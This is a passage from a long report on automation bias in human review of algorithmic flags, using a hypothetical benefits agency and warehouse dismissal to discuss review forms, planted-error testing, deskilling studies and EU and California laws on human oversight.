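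The specialists decided better with less information because the simpler signal brought their decisions closer to the AI's. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying. Each right decision earns the same bonus, so the specialist should approve, but a cautious one might refuse. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't tell this applicant from one at 95%, and she approves both. Following the AI more closely helped here because the specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI had. A caseworker with an incomplete record should follow the AI less closely, and a screen that shows only "overpaid" would make that harder.

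A review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. "Employer report missing since May: check leaving date" is therefore a better message than "Send demand for $2,275". The model's score also justifies only the first message.

### Warnings from a second source

People are poor at noticing wrong outputs on their own. Green and Chen found that, in nearly every condition, people relied on the risk score no more when it was accurate than when it was not, and sometimes less. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. So there is a case for telling reviewers which outputs to check.

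A general warning gives reviewers no reason to doubt one score more than another, because it applies equally to every defendant. In another COMPAS experiment, some of the 225 online workers read a warning that the score might treat racial minorities unfairly. Their predictions were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for people who saw the score without the warning. The difference was not significant.

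A June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested case-by-case warnings. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the recommendations contained planted errors for all the physicians. Half of the physicians also saw an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

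This is encouraging, since the participants were professionals and half of the recommendations were wrong. However, the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. Another model could also detect the planted errors from the written case. But three models that read the agency's file would all find a wage for June and would probably all show green. A caseworker who had learned to rely on the light would then have one more reason not to ring, and could make an error of omission.

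A useful warning about missing data has to come from different data, such as a list of the months in which each employer reported. The agency already needs that list to choose claims for review. The same rule could also turn the light red when a report is missing, which would catch errors that three language models could not.

### The raw record and the claimant

Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, automation bias occurs only when contrary evidence was available. If the leaving letter never reached the agency and the caseworker has no way to ask for it, she can review the demand as carefully as possible and still be wrong to approve it. The agency has to give her access to the missing evidence, because telling her to be more critical would not help.

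First, the caseworker should be able to see the original records, with the date of each employer report and a blank where no report arrived, instead of a row of wages in which the program has filled the gaps. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Hotline workers in Allegheny County could open the records behind a faulty score, and radiologists improved when researchers gave them patient information that the AI lacked. Most experiments on automation bias give people a fixed set of facts, so they can't show how much it helps to phone someone for more information. The agency's own comparison of caseworkers with and without enquiries would be better evidence than any of these studies.

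The claimant often knows the missing fact, but the caseworker's wording matters. Some Robodebt recipients, for example, confirmed their annual pay without knowing how the department would use it. A caseworker who asks "Do you agree that you earned 13,000 dollars?" risks the same mistake, and should instead ask for the fact that decides the claim: "When did you last work there, and what was your last payslip?" The caseworker should also explain what the answer is for and offer help to anyone who can't find the document.

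Asking both the employer and the claimant makes sense because a payroll office can misread a date, and a claimant has an interest in the result. If the two agree, the caseworker can usually close the claim. If they don't, she at least knows what the dispute is about.

### Time, caseload and the effort of correcting

Disagreeing with a system often takes more work than agreeing with it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 paid online workers in the United States. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures, presented as AI-generated, against tables from company reports. When a figure was wrong, half of the workers only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value.

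Having to type a correction made people less willing to reject any figure, right or wrong. They accepted more wrong figures, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as an example of automation bias, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to type a correction. Accuracy was the same in an analysis that allowed for differences between the workers.

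Whether making approval easier than rejection does damage depends on how many of the outputs are wrong. Of the agency's incomplete flags, 70% are wrong, so its review form shouldn't favor approval. If rejecting a flag takes a written reason and approving one takes only a click, a tired caseworker will approve it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for either decision. Beck and colleagues did not test this requirement, but it removes the imbalance they studied.

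The kind of error mattered much more than the typing. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise. Neither a cash bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor three wrong figures in a row at the start made a difference. Workers with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate.

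The evidence on how time affects review is mixed. Barot reports that people follow an algorithm closely when they have very little time to decide, but *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the research on time pressure ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, slower workers caught more errors, after adjusting for other differences, but also rejected more correct figures. The slower workers may simply have been more careful people.

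A reviewer also needs enough time to get outside information. If tracing a leaving date takes half an hour, the 300 incomplete flags need 150 hours, or four weeks of one caseworker's time. If her manager allows one week, she can either reread all 300 files for seven and a half minutes each or trace 75 dates. With the catch rates used earlier, rereading gives the right decision on 123 claims. Tracing 75 dates and dropping the other 225 flags gives the right decision on about 225 claims.

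The agency should therefore base the number of reviews on how long a proper one takes, and decide in advance what happens to flags that nobody has time to review. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. On that view, the manager who allowed seven and a half minutes is responsible for the wrong letters, and more training for the caseworker would not address the cause.

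### Authority to reject

A caseworker may find the leaving letter, believe it, and still approve the demand because rejecting it would get her into trouble. Barot explains that people will blame a reviewer who wrongly overrides the system, but may blame the system if she follows it and the decision proves wrong, so a cautious employee will approve flags she doubts.

There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in offices like the agency's. The bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before a re-election vote were professionals under real pressure, but answering to voters is very different from answering to a manager, as a caseworker does. Most laboratory experiments can't help, because an online volunteer who rejects the advice risks losing at most a small bonus.

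The sensible measures are easy enough to adopt without stronger evidence. The caseworker should be able to reject a flag on her own authority. If she needs a supervisor's signature to reject a flag but not to approve one, the agency has recreated the imbalance in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and rejecting a flag now involves embarrassment as well as extra typing. Managers should not set a target for overrides in either direction, or count the money recovered when they assess her work. Someone who isn't responsible for the savings should hear any complaint that she rejects too many flags.

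She should still answer for her decisions. Accountability is one factor in automation bias, and a reviewer whom nobody questions has little reason to make a difficult call. The agency can check every decision the same way, by asking whether the evidence she recorded supports it. She would then have to defend approving a demand without a leaving date as well as rejecting one.

### Rejecting good advice

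People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Barot describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human predictions over the algorithm's, even though the human error rate was up to twice as high. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles, low-confidence labels had a similar effect, and people often kept a wrong answer when the advice was right.

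Feedback can make reviewers less accurate. Green and Chen told one group what had happened after each estimate, and this made them less accurate than people who saw the risk score without feedback. The outcome was always yes or no, and many people responded by moving their estimates towards 0% or 100%, away from the score. An agency that tells caseworkers how each claim turned out should also show them results over many claims, so that they don't give one wrong flag too much weight.

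Any measure that makes reviewers more suspicious of everything also leads them to reject some correct flags. Suppose a stern warning leads the caseworker to reject an extra 10% of all flags, whether right or wrong. The table uses the earlier costs of 10 for a wrongful debt and 5 for a missed overpayment.

| Employer records | Extra errors caught | Extra right flags lost | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
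| Complete | 3 | 27 | +105 |
| Incomplete | 21 | 9 | –165 |

The warning helps on incomplete records but does harm on complete ones, so the agency should attach it only to claims with a missing report. Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptical workers were more accurate doesn't contradict this, because four of the seven figures on which they measured accuracy were wrong. On records where 90% of flags are right, the same scepticism could easily lower accuracy.

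### A review form for one incomplete claim

This form, filled in with example entries, is for the case of the woman who left her job in May. Her employer's last report covers April, her benefit began on 1 June, and the model has flagged her payments from June to August. The caseworker completes parts A and B before seeing the model's conclusion. The caseworker must name the evidence for approving or rejecting the flag, and may not approve a demand while the deciding fact is missing.

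| Part | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A. The file | What do I have to decide? | Whether she earned wages between 1 June and 31 August |
| | Which facts are missing? | Employer reports from May onwards. The wages shown for those months are copies of April's |
| | What would settle the claim, and who has it? | Leaving date and final payslip. Her employer and she herself should have both |
| | What do I conclude from the file alone? | Cannot tell |
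| B. Enquiries | What did the employer tell me? | Payroll office, by telephone, 14 September: her last day was 22 May. Leaving letter arrived by email |
| | What did the claimant tell me? | By telephone, 14 September: she stopped on 22 May and has had no work since. Final payslip arrived on 16 September |
| | If I could not reach someone, what did I try, and when will I try again? | Reached both |
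| | What do I conclude now, and from which documents? | Not overpaid. Leaving letter and final payslip |
| C. The model | What did the model conclude? | Overpaid, 90% |
| | Does it rely on anything I have not checked? | No. It used the copied wage |
| | What is my final decision? If I changed my mind after seeing the model's conclusion, why? | Reject the flag. No change |
| D. Afterwards | What must we correct? | Enter the leaving date, remove the copied wages and tell the model's developers |
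| | Did I have enough time? | Yes, 35 minutes |

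## Checking that the review keeps working

A caseworker who rings every employer in September may have stopped doing so by March, and her approvals would look much the same. An article on the legal site Mondaq distinguishes a stated control, such as a policy that a person reviews every output, from the mechanism that makes it work and the records that prove it worked. The article says an approval record may not show what information the reviewer had or whether she made her own assessment.

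The review form in the last section records the caseworker's evidence, enquiries and time, and the agency should add the result of any appeal. These records are not enough to calculate the catch rate, because that requires knowing whether each flag was correct.

### Override rates and time per case

The override rate is the easiest figure to calculate and probably the easiest to misread. If a share e of flags is wrong, and the caseworker has a catch rate of c and rejects a share f of the right flags, she overrides

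e × c + (1 – e) × f

On the incomplete records, 70% of flags are wrong. A caseworker who rejects 90% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones overrides 66% of all flags (63% + 3%). The table compares her with three others.

| Flags that are wrong | Catch rate | Right flags rejected | Override rate | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% | 90% |
| 70% | 66% | 66% | 66% | 56% |
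| 70% | 50% | 10% | 38% | 62% |
| 35% | 90% | 10% | 38% | 90% |

The caseworker in the second row rejects two flags in three without reading them, and her override rate is the same as the first caseworker's. The caseworkers in the last two rows also have the same rate, although one misses half of the wrong flags and the other is as good as ever but works on better data. So if the rate fell from 66% to 38%, the manager would need to know how many flags were wrong to tell whether the caseworker had stopped ringing employers or the employers had started reporting on time.

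Override rates are more useful for comparing caseworkers who receive claims at random from the same pool, since they all face about the same share of wrong flags. A large difference in their rates then means they are handling flags differently, but it doesn't show who is right. Complete and incomplete records again need separate override rates. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that an average gain from people working with AI can hide rare but severe failures.

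Time per case can show that a review did not happen. If tracing a leaving date takes half an hour and most claims close in two minutes, caseworkers are not tracing the date on most claims. The agency should look at the whole spread of times, because an average can hide the short reviews. A caseworker who spends two minutes on 80% of claims and two hours on the rest averages about 26 minutes. Long times are weak evidence of a review, since she may have been on hold or at lunch. The share of claims on which she reached someone who had the missing fact is a better sign.

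### Planting errors

To measure the catch rate directly, the agency can give caseworkers flags that it already knows to be wrong. Suppose it plants 50 among the incomplete claims and the caseworkers reject 45. The estimated catch rate is 90%, but 50 cases leave a good deal of room for luck. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. With a share p caught out of n planted, its two ends are

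[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 – p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 out of 50, this gives about 79% to 96%. (A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 – p)/n), fails near the extremes. If the caseworkers caught all 50, it would give 100% to 100%, as if no doubt remained, while Wilson's gives 93% to 100%.)

With the costs assumed earlier, the agency would do better to drop the incomplete flags if the catch rate is below 88%. The interval includes 88%, so the test doesn't establish whether the rate is high enough.

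| Planted | Caught | Estimate | 95% interval | Compared with 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 37% to 63% | Below |
| 50 | 39 | 78% | 65% to 87% | Below |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 79% to 96% | Unclear |
| 50 | 49 | 98% | 90% to 100% | Above |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% | Unclear |

At an observed rate of 90%, it takes more than about 1,014 planted flags (1.96² × 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.02²) for the lower end of the interval to rise above 88%. That is more than three times the number of real incomplete flags. At an observed rate of 95%, about 83 planted flags would be enough.

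The agency shouldn't plant a thousand flags, because 50 are enough to expose a serious decline in the catch rate, which would do a lot of harm. Smaller errors matter less. At a catch rate of 88%, reviewing the incomplete flags works about as well as dropping them, so choosing the wrong plan does little harm when the true rate is close to that. Fifty flags are too few to judge individual caseworkers, though. If five caseworkers get ten planted flags each and one of them catches nine, the interval for her true catch rate runs from 60% to 98%.

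The agency should also plant some flags it knows are correct, because otherwise a caseworker who rejects every flag would score 50 out of 50.

### False bombs in the baggage

Airports have used planted errors for many years. Dangerous items are so rare in passengers' bags that screeners can get little practice, so a method called threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require this method and that authorities also use the results to find screeners who detect too few threats. The paper also notes that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. Screeners who have learned to recognise the fakes might score well and still miss real threats.

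Somebody also has to collect the results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* that some airports' results were missing from the national database in every year it examined between 2009 and 2014. The gaps limited how far the Transportation Security Administration could use the results to improve training. The administration issued new procedures in October 2016.

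A benefits claim is harder to fake than a bag, because a good caseworker will call the employer, and the payroll office will have no record of an invented claimant. The agency can instead have a second team fully investigate some real flags, keep those that prove wrong, and pass them to the caseworkers in their original state. Caseworkers who call the employer will then get genuine answers, though the employer may get two calls about the same person.

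Each planted claim of this kind concerns a real person, so the agency has to block any demand before the caseworker opens the file. If she approves the flag, the agency should count her mistake in the test results and take no action against the person. The agency also needs a lawful basis for using someone's record this way, and it should remove details the test doesn't need.

Reviewing planted claims also delays real ones. At half an hour each, 50 planted claims take 25 hours. They might also make caseworkers more suspicious than their ordinary work justifies. If 30 of 300 complete records have wrong flags, adding 50 planted records with wrong flags would raise the share of records with wrong flags from 10% to 23%.

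Secret tests can also make staff feel spied on. The agency should tell them that it plants claims, though not which ones, and agree beforehand on what it will do with the results. If caseworkers score poorly, the agency should first ask whether they had enough time and could reach the employers. Disciplining a caseworker over her results on ten planted claims would be unfair, because the interval around her score is so wide.

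### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Testing reviewers repeatedly is worthwhile only if they change as they use AI. The best-known evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

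The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations, or 22.4%. The drop was 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

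The two periods differed in other ways. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the number rose because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, and those patients may have differed from the earlier ones.

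A later trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
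|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. That is plausible, but the trials also used different software and different measures, and three of the less experienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence on relying on AI, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

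Neither colonoscopy study measured whether doctors caught the software's mistakes, which is what matters most for sign-off. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research closer to that question. People who used systems that gave direct answers, instead of helping them deliberate, came to rely on them more over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, these people were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how fast this happens or how many errors people missed.

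Doing well with help is also weak evidence of a person's own skill. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real. According to the MIT Media Lab, a chatbot's help raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but Mansoor reports that relying on it too much could weaken people's own ability to recognise misinformation.

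A better model may make the problem worse. Keeping people vigilant costs more as errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which recommends systems whose weak points people can predict. A marker for missing employer reports shows the caseworker one such weak point.

### Measuring the effect of repeated use

Most trials of AI assistance ignore the possibility that people change. In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with it. They propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose the agency's caseworkers got these results in the sixth month of a trial:

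| Access to the model's conclusion | Right decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time in month six | 86% |
| Since month one | 78% |
| For five months, then removed | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain from seeing the conclusion for the first time, here 6 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long use and first use, here a loss of 8 points. Their sum is the global effect, a loss of 2 points compared with never having the model. A one-day trial would have shown only the 6-point gain. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have lost access with people who never had it. Here it is –6 points, which would suggest a loss of skill.

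Switching the model on and off at random for the same caseworkers is a short cut that can mislead, because having used the model may already have affected the decisions they make without it. In Budzyń and colleagues' study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI software was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without. Comparing only the two later figures suggests a benefit of about 3 points, even though both are below the original rate.

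Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the model throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop using it at different times. Over six months, this takes at least 12 groups: one that always has the model, one that never does, five that start on different dates and five that stop on different dates. An office with eight caseworkers has too few people for this. The method also assumes that the model stays fixed and that caseworkers don't influence one another, which is unlikely if they share an office.

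A small agency can repeat its planted tests instead and compare the results over time. Caseworkers will catch fewer of the wrong flags if they start to follow the model too readily, and will reject more of the right ones if they tire of it and ignore it. The comparison helps a manager choose a remedy, though it won't prove that the model caused the change.

### People who never appeal

The agency can count appeals at no extra cost, and each successful one identifies a real mistake, but appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest. In the earlier example of 300 incomplete flags, a caseworker who catches 90% of the wrong ones lets through 21 wrongful debts, and one who catches 50% lets through 105. If 10% of the people wrongly charged appeal in the first case and 2% in the second, the agency sees about two appeals either way.

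A low appeal rate may only mean that people never saw the letter, as happened to many under Robodebt, or could not face a dispute. Appeals also don't reveal cases where the agency wrongly dropped a flag, since nobody appeals a decision in their own favor.

Random full investigations can fill this gap. Suppose the first caseworker has approved 102 flags and rejected 198. A separate team investigates 50 of each, chosen at random, before any demand goes out. It finds that 10 of the approved flags and 48 of the rejected ones were wrong. Scaling up gives the following estimates:

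- wrong flags approved: 102 × 10/50 = about 20
- wrong flags rejected: 198 × 48/50 = about 190
- catch rate: 190 / (190 + 20) = about 90%

Allowing for chance among the approved flags gives a range of roughly 85% to 94%. This is narrower than the range from 50 planted errors, but it takes 100 investigations. The investigations also test the review on gaps that occur in real records, and they reveal the share of flags that are wrong, which is needed to interpret the override rate. They also show that even with this good caseworker, about one approved demand in five is wrong, which can't be seen from the catch rate alone.

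The team must not replace people it can't reach with people who answer the phone, because the cases of hard-to-reach people may contain the most errors. It should try another address or a visit, and separately report the cases it couldn't settle.

The agency should also contact a random sample of people who have already paid. It can ask whether they received and understood the letter, and when they last worked for the employer concerned. Some will have paid a debt they didn't owe because arguing seemed harder. The agency should repay them without waiting for an appeal, and look for everyone else whose record has the same fault.

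### When to stop

An agency that waits until something goes wrong to decide what counts as too wrong will be tempted to carry on. It should write down the signs before the first letter goes out. For the invented agency, they might be these:

| Sign | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| A data source fails, or the marker for missing reports stops working | Holds every demand that relies on those data |
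| Caseworkers catch 39 or fewer of 50 planted wrong flags | Drops incomplete flags until it has found the cause |
| Investigations find clearly more than one wrong demand in five | Holds approved demands and checks them again |
| Several successful appeals have the same cause | Holds all claims with that feature |
| An approved demand has no document behind it | Withdraws it and checks that caseworker's other approvals |
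| Caseworkers have less time than an enquiry takes | Drops or postpones the flags they can't check |
| Test results or appeal records stop arriving | Holds new demands until they resume |

The limit of 39 will sometimes give a false alarm. If the true catch rate is exactly 88%, caseworkers will catch 39 or fewer in about 3% of tests, so monthly tests have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The limit detects a fall to 70% in about 92% of tests, but a fall to 80% in only about 42%. A stricter limit would detect smaller declines sooner but cause more false alarms. The agency should accept a few false alarms, because a pause mostly delays the recovery of money, while a wrongful debt may leave someone unable to pay rent.

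The person who can order a pause should not be responsible for the savings. She also needs a way to make the pause take effect the same day, such as a setting that holds all outgoing letters. Caseworkers can keep making enquiries during the pause.

Before restarting, the agency should find the cause, correct it and pass a new test with different planted claims. It also has to recheck every demand approved since the last test it passed, including those that people have already paid.

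## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Some laws require a person to act before a decision based on a system's conclusions takes effect, while others only let the affected person ask for a review afterwards. An employee's dismissal is a better example of these differences than a benefits claim, because more of the laws cover it.

Suppose a warehouse scores its packers by dividing the items each one packs by the hours on her roster. One packer's roster shows 480 hours over 12 weeks, but she spent 160 of those hours on approved leave. She packed 19,200 items in the other 320, which is 60 an hour. The personnel system records her leave but doesn't send it to the scoring software. The software divides 19,200 by 480, gets 40 an hour, and reports with 95% confidence that she is below the target of 50, so her employer dismisses her.

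The table compares the main rules. The last one covers health insurance and wouldn't help her, but it is unusually strict about information.

| Rule | Which decisions | When a person reviews | What the reviewer needs | Incomplete data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 (since 2018) | Solely automated ones with serious effects | On request, if an exception permits the automated decision | Authority, competence and all relevant data, according to regulators | Separate right to have data completed |
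| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 for employment) | Listed high-risk uses | While the system is in use, with no duty to approve each decision | Competence, training, authority and awareness of automation bias | Duties on training and input data |
| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Discipline and dismissal | Before the decision, if the employer relies primarily on the output | Evidence to corroborate the decision | Bars output that the reviewer finds incomplete |
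| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Significant decisions without human involvement | On appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out | Understanding of the output, other relevant information and authority | Reviewer must consider what the person submits |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Listed decisions that an output materially influences | On request, after an adverse outcome | Training, authority and primary evidence | Right to correct data but not scores |
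| California SB 1120 (since January 2025) | Denials of care as medically unnecessary | Before the decision | A licence and clinical competence | Reviewer must consider the patient's own history |

### "Solely automated" decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a dismissal plainly does. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

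Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to take a decision outside that rule, an employer could avoid the article by having a clerk press a button. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, token involvement therefore does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam court of appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. It found that human involvement in those decisions was not much more than symbolic.

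The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that someone will repay and supplies it to lenders, argued that only the lender makes a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise applicants would lack protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could claim it hadn't made a decision. The Court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on the score for the rule to apply. It had little need to, because according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

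If the warehouse's software dismissed the packer by itself, Article 22 would apply, and her employer would struggle to argue that an automatic dismissal was necessary for her contract. If a manager glanced at the 40 and approved the dismissal, Article 22 would probably still apply. SCHUFA helps her most clearly if an outside company calculates the score. Its effect is less settled if her employer calculates it.

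But suppose the manager spends an hour on her case, talks to her supervisor and still doesn't learn about the leave. Article 22 no longer applies, although the dismissal is just as wrong. She would have to rely on other parts of the GDPR, which require personal data to be accurate and entitle her to have incomplete data completed. She could get the 160 hours added, but whether she got her job back would depend mainly on national employment law.

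In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 that would make the contract exception easier to use, so an employer should check the current text. A separate directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is stricter for people who work through apps such as Uber's. It requires a human to make any decision to terminate a worker's account.

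### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate workers' performance, or help decide whether to dismiss them, as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

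Few laws name a psychological tendency, as this one does with automation bias, but the duty it imposes is modest. It concerns what the system and the organisation enable the reviewer to do, and a reviewer who is fully aware of the bias can still approve a wrong conclusion. The physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had all taken a course on evaluating such output critically.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. The Act comes closest to that for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm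 a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The packer's manager could therefore have every power that Article 14 requires and never use any of them in her case. The duty on input data might help more, since her employer controlled both the roster and the leave records. But that duty requires data to be "sufficiently representative", which more naturally describes a whole dataset than one worker's record with leave missing, so she couldn't count on it. Article 86 would entitle her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the explanation mentioned 480 hours, she would see the mistake at once.

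None of this would help her yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Corroborating a dismissal in California

California's governor signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, has three main rules on dismissal and discipline:

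- An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system.
- If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision.
- If it can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", it may not use that output for the decision.

The second rule has a large gap because it lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output, instead of other evidence such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or witness interviews. In the packer's case, a manager could take the roster and the packing log, divide 19,200 by 480 and get 40 again. The wording seems to allow this, though he would have corroborated only the arithmetic and learned nothing about the leave.

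A manager who opened the personnel file would find the 160 hours and conclude that the score was incomplete, and the employer would then have to stop using it. So the ban on incomplete output protects her only if somebody checks that file. The version that the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed in June would have made this more likely by requiring an independent investigation, but the final text doesn't require one.

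She would learn about the score when she lost her job. Her employer would have to tell her in writing that it had relied primarily on an automated system and that a person had corroborated the output. She could then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used. She would see the error if the description included the 480 hours, but might not if it listed only "hours and items packed". The law doesn't require the employer to list data that the system left out, or to reconsider its decision.

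Another part of SB 947, which bars employers from using an automated system to violate employment law, might help her more. If her leave was legally protected, as some family or medical leave is, a score that counted it against her could be unlawful whatever the reviewer did.

### What "primarily relies" might mean

SB 947 doesn't define "primarily relies", although the duty to corroborate depends on that phrase. Suppose the warehouse's software lists the 20 slowest packers, and a manager reads their supervisors' comments and chooses 5 of them to dismiss. He might say he relied primarily on the comments, while one of the dismissed packers might say he would never have considered her without the list, and both could be telling the truth.

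One possible test is whether the employer would have dismissed her without the software's output. Another is how much weight the manager gave to each piece of evidence, which is harder to prove and easier to describe favourably afterwards. An employer's past decisions don't settle whether the manager relied on the software either. If managers dismissed 97 of the last 100 people the software recommended dismissing, they may have been following it, or its recommendations may usually have been right.

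The vagueness is a risk for employers too. In a case about these duties, once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the duties. But the clause on proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties refer to a "disciplinary or termination decision", so an employer might argue that it needn't prove anything about an ordinary dismissal. "Deactivation" appears to be left over from earlier drafts.

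The version history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier drafts also let workers sue for damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the final law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A union and an employer can waive the law if their agreement does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management.

For these reasons, an employer would be wise to treat any score that puts someone on a dismissal list as one it "primarily relies on". Corroborating each dismissal costs much less than arguing over what that undefined phrase means.

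### Human involvement under California's privacy rules

California's rules on automated decision-making technology start six months earlier, on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that they apply only to businesses covered by that law. A small warehouse may not be covered.

The rules apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision, such as a dismissal, without human involvement. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have authority to change the result. A manager who looked only at the packer's score of 40 would fail this test, because the packer's leave was also relevant. A manager who only recalculated the score, which SB 947 seems to permit, would fail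 for the same reason.

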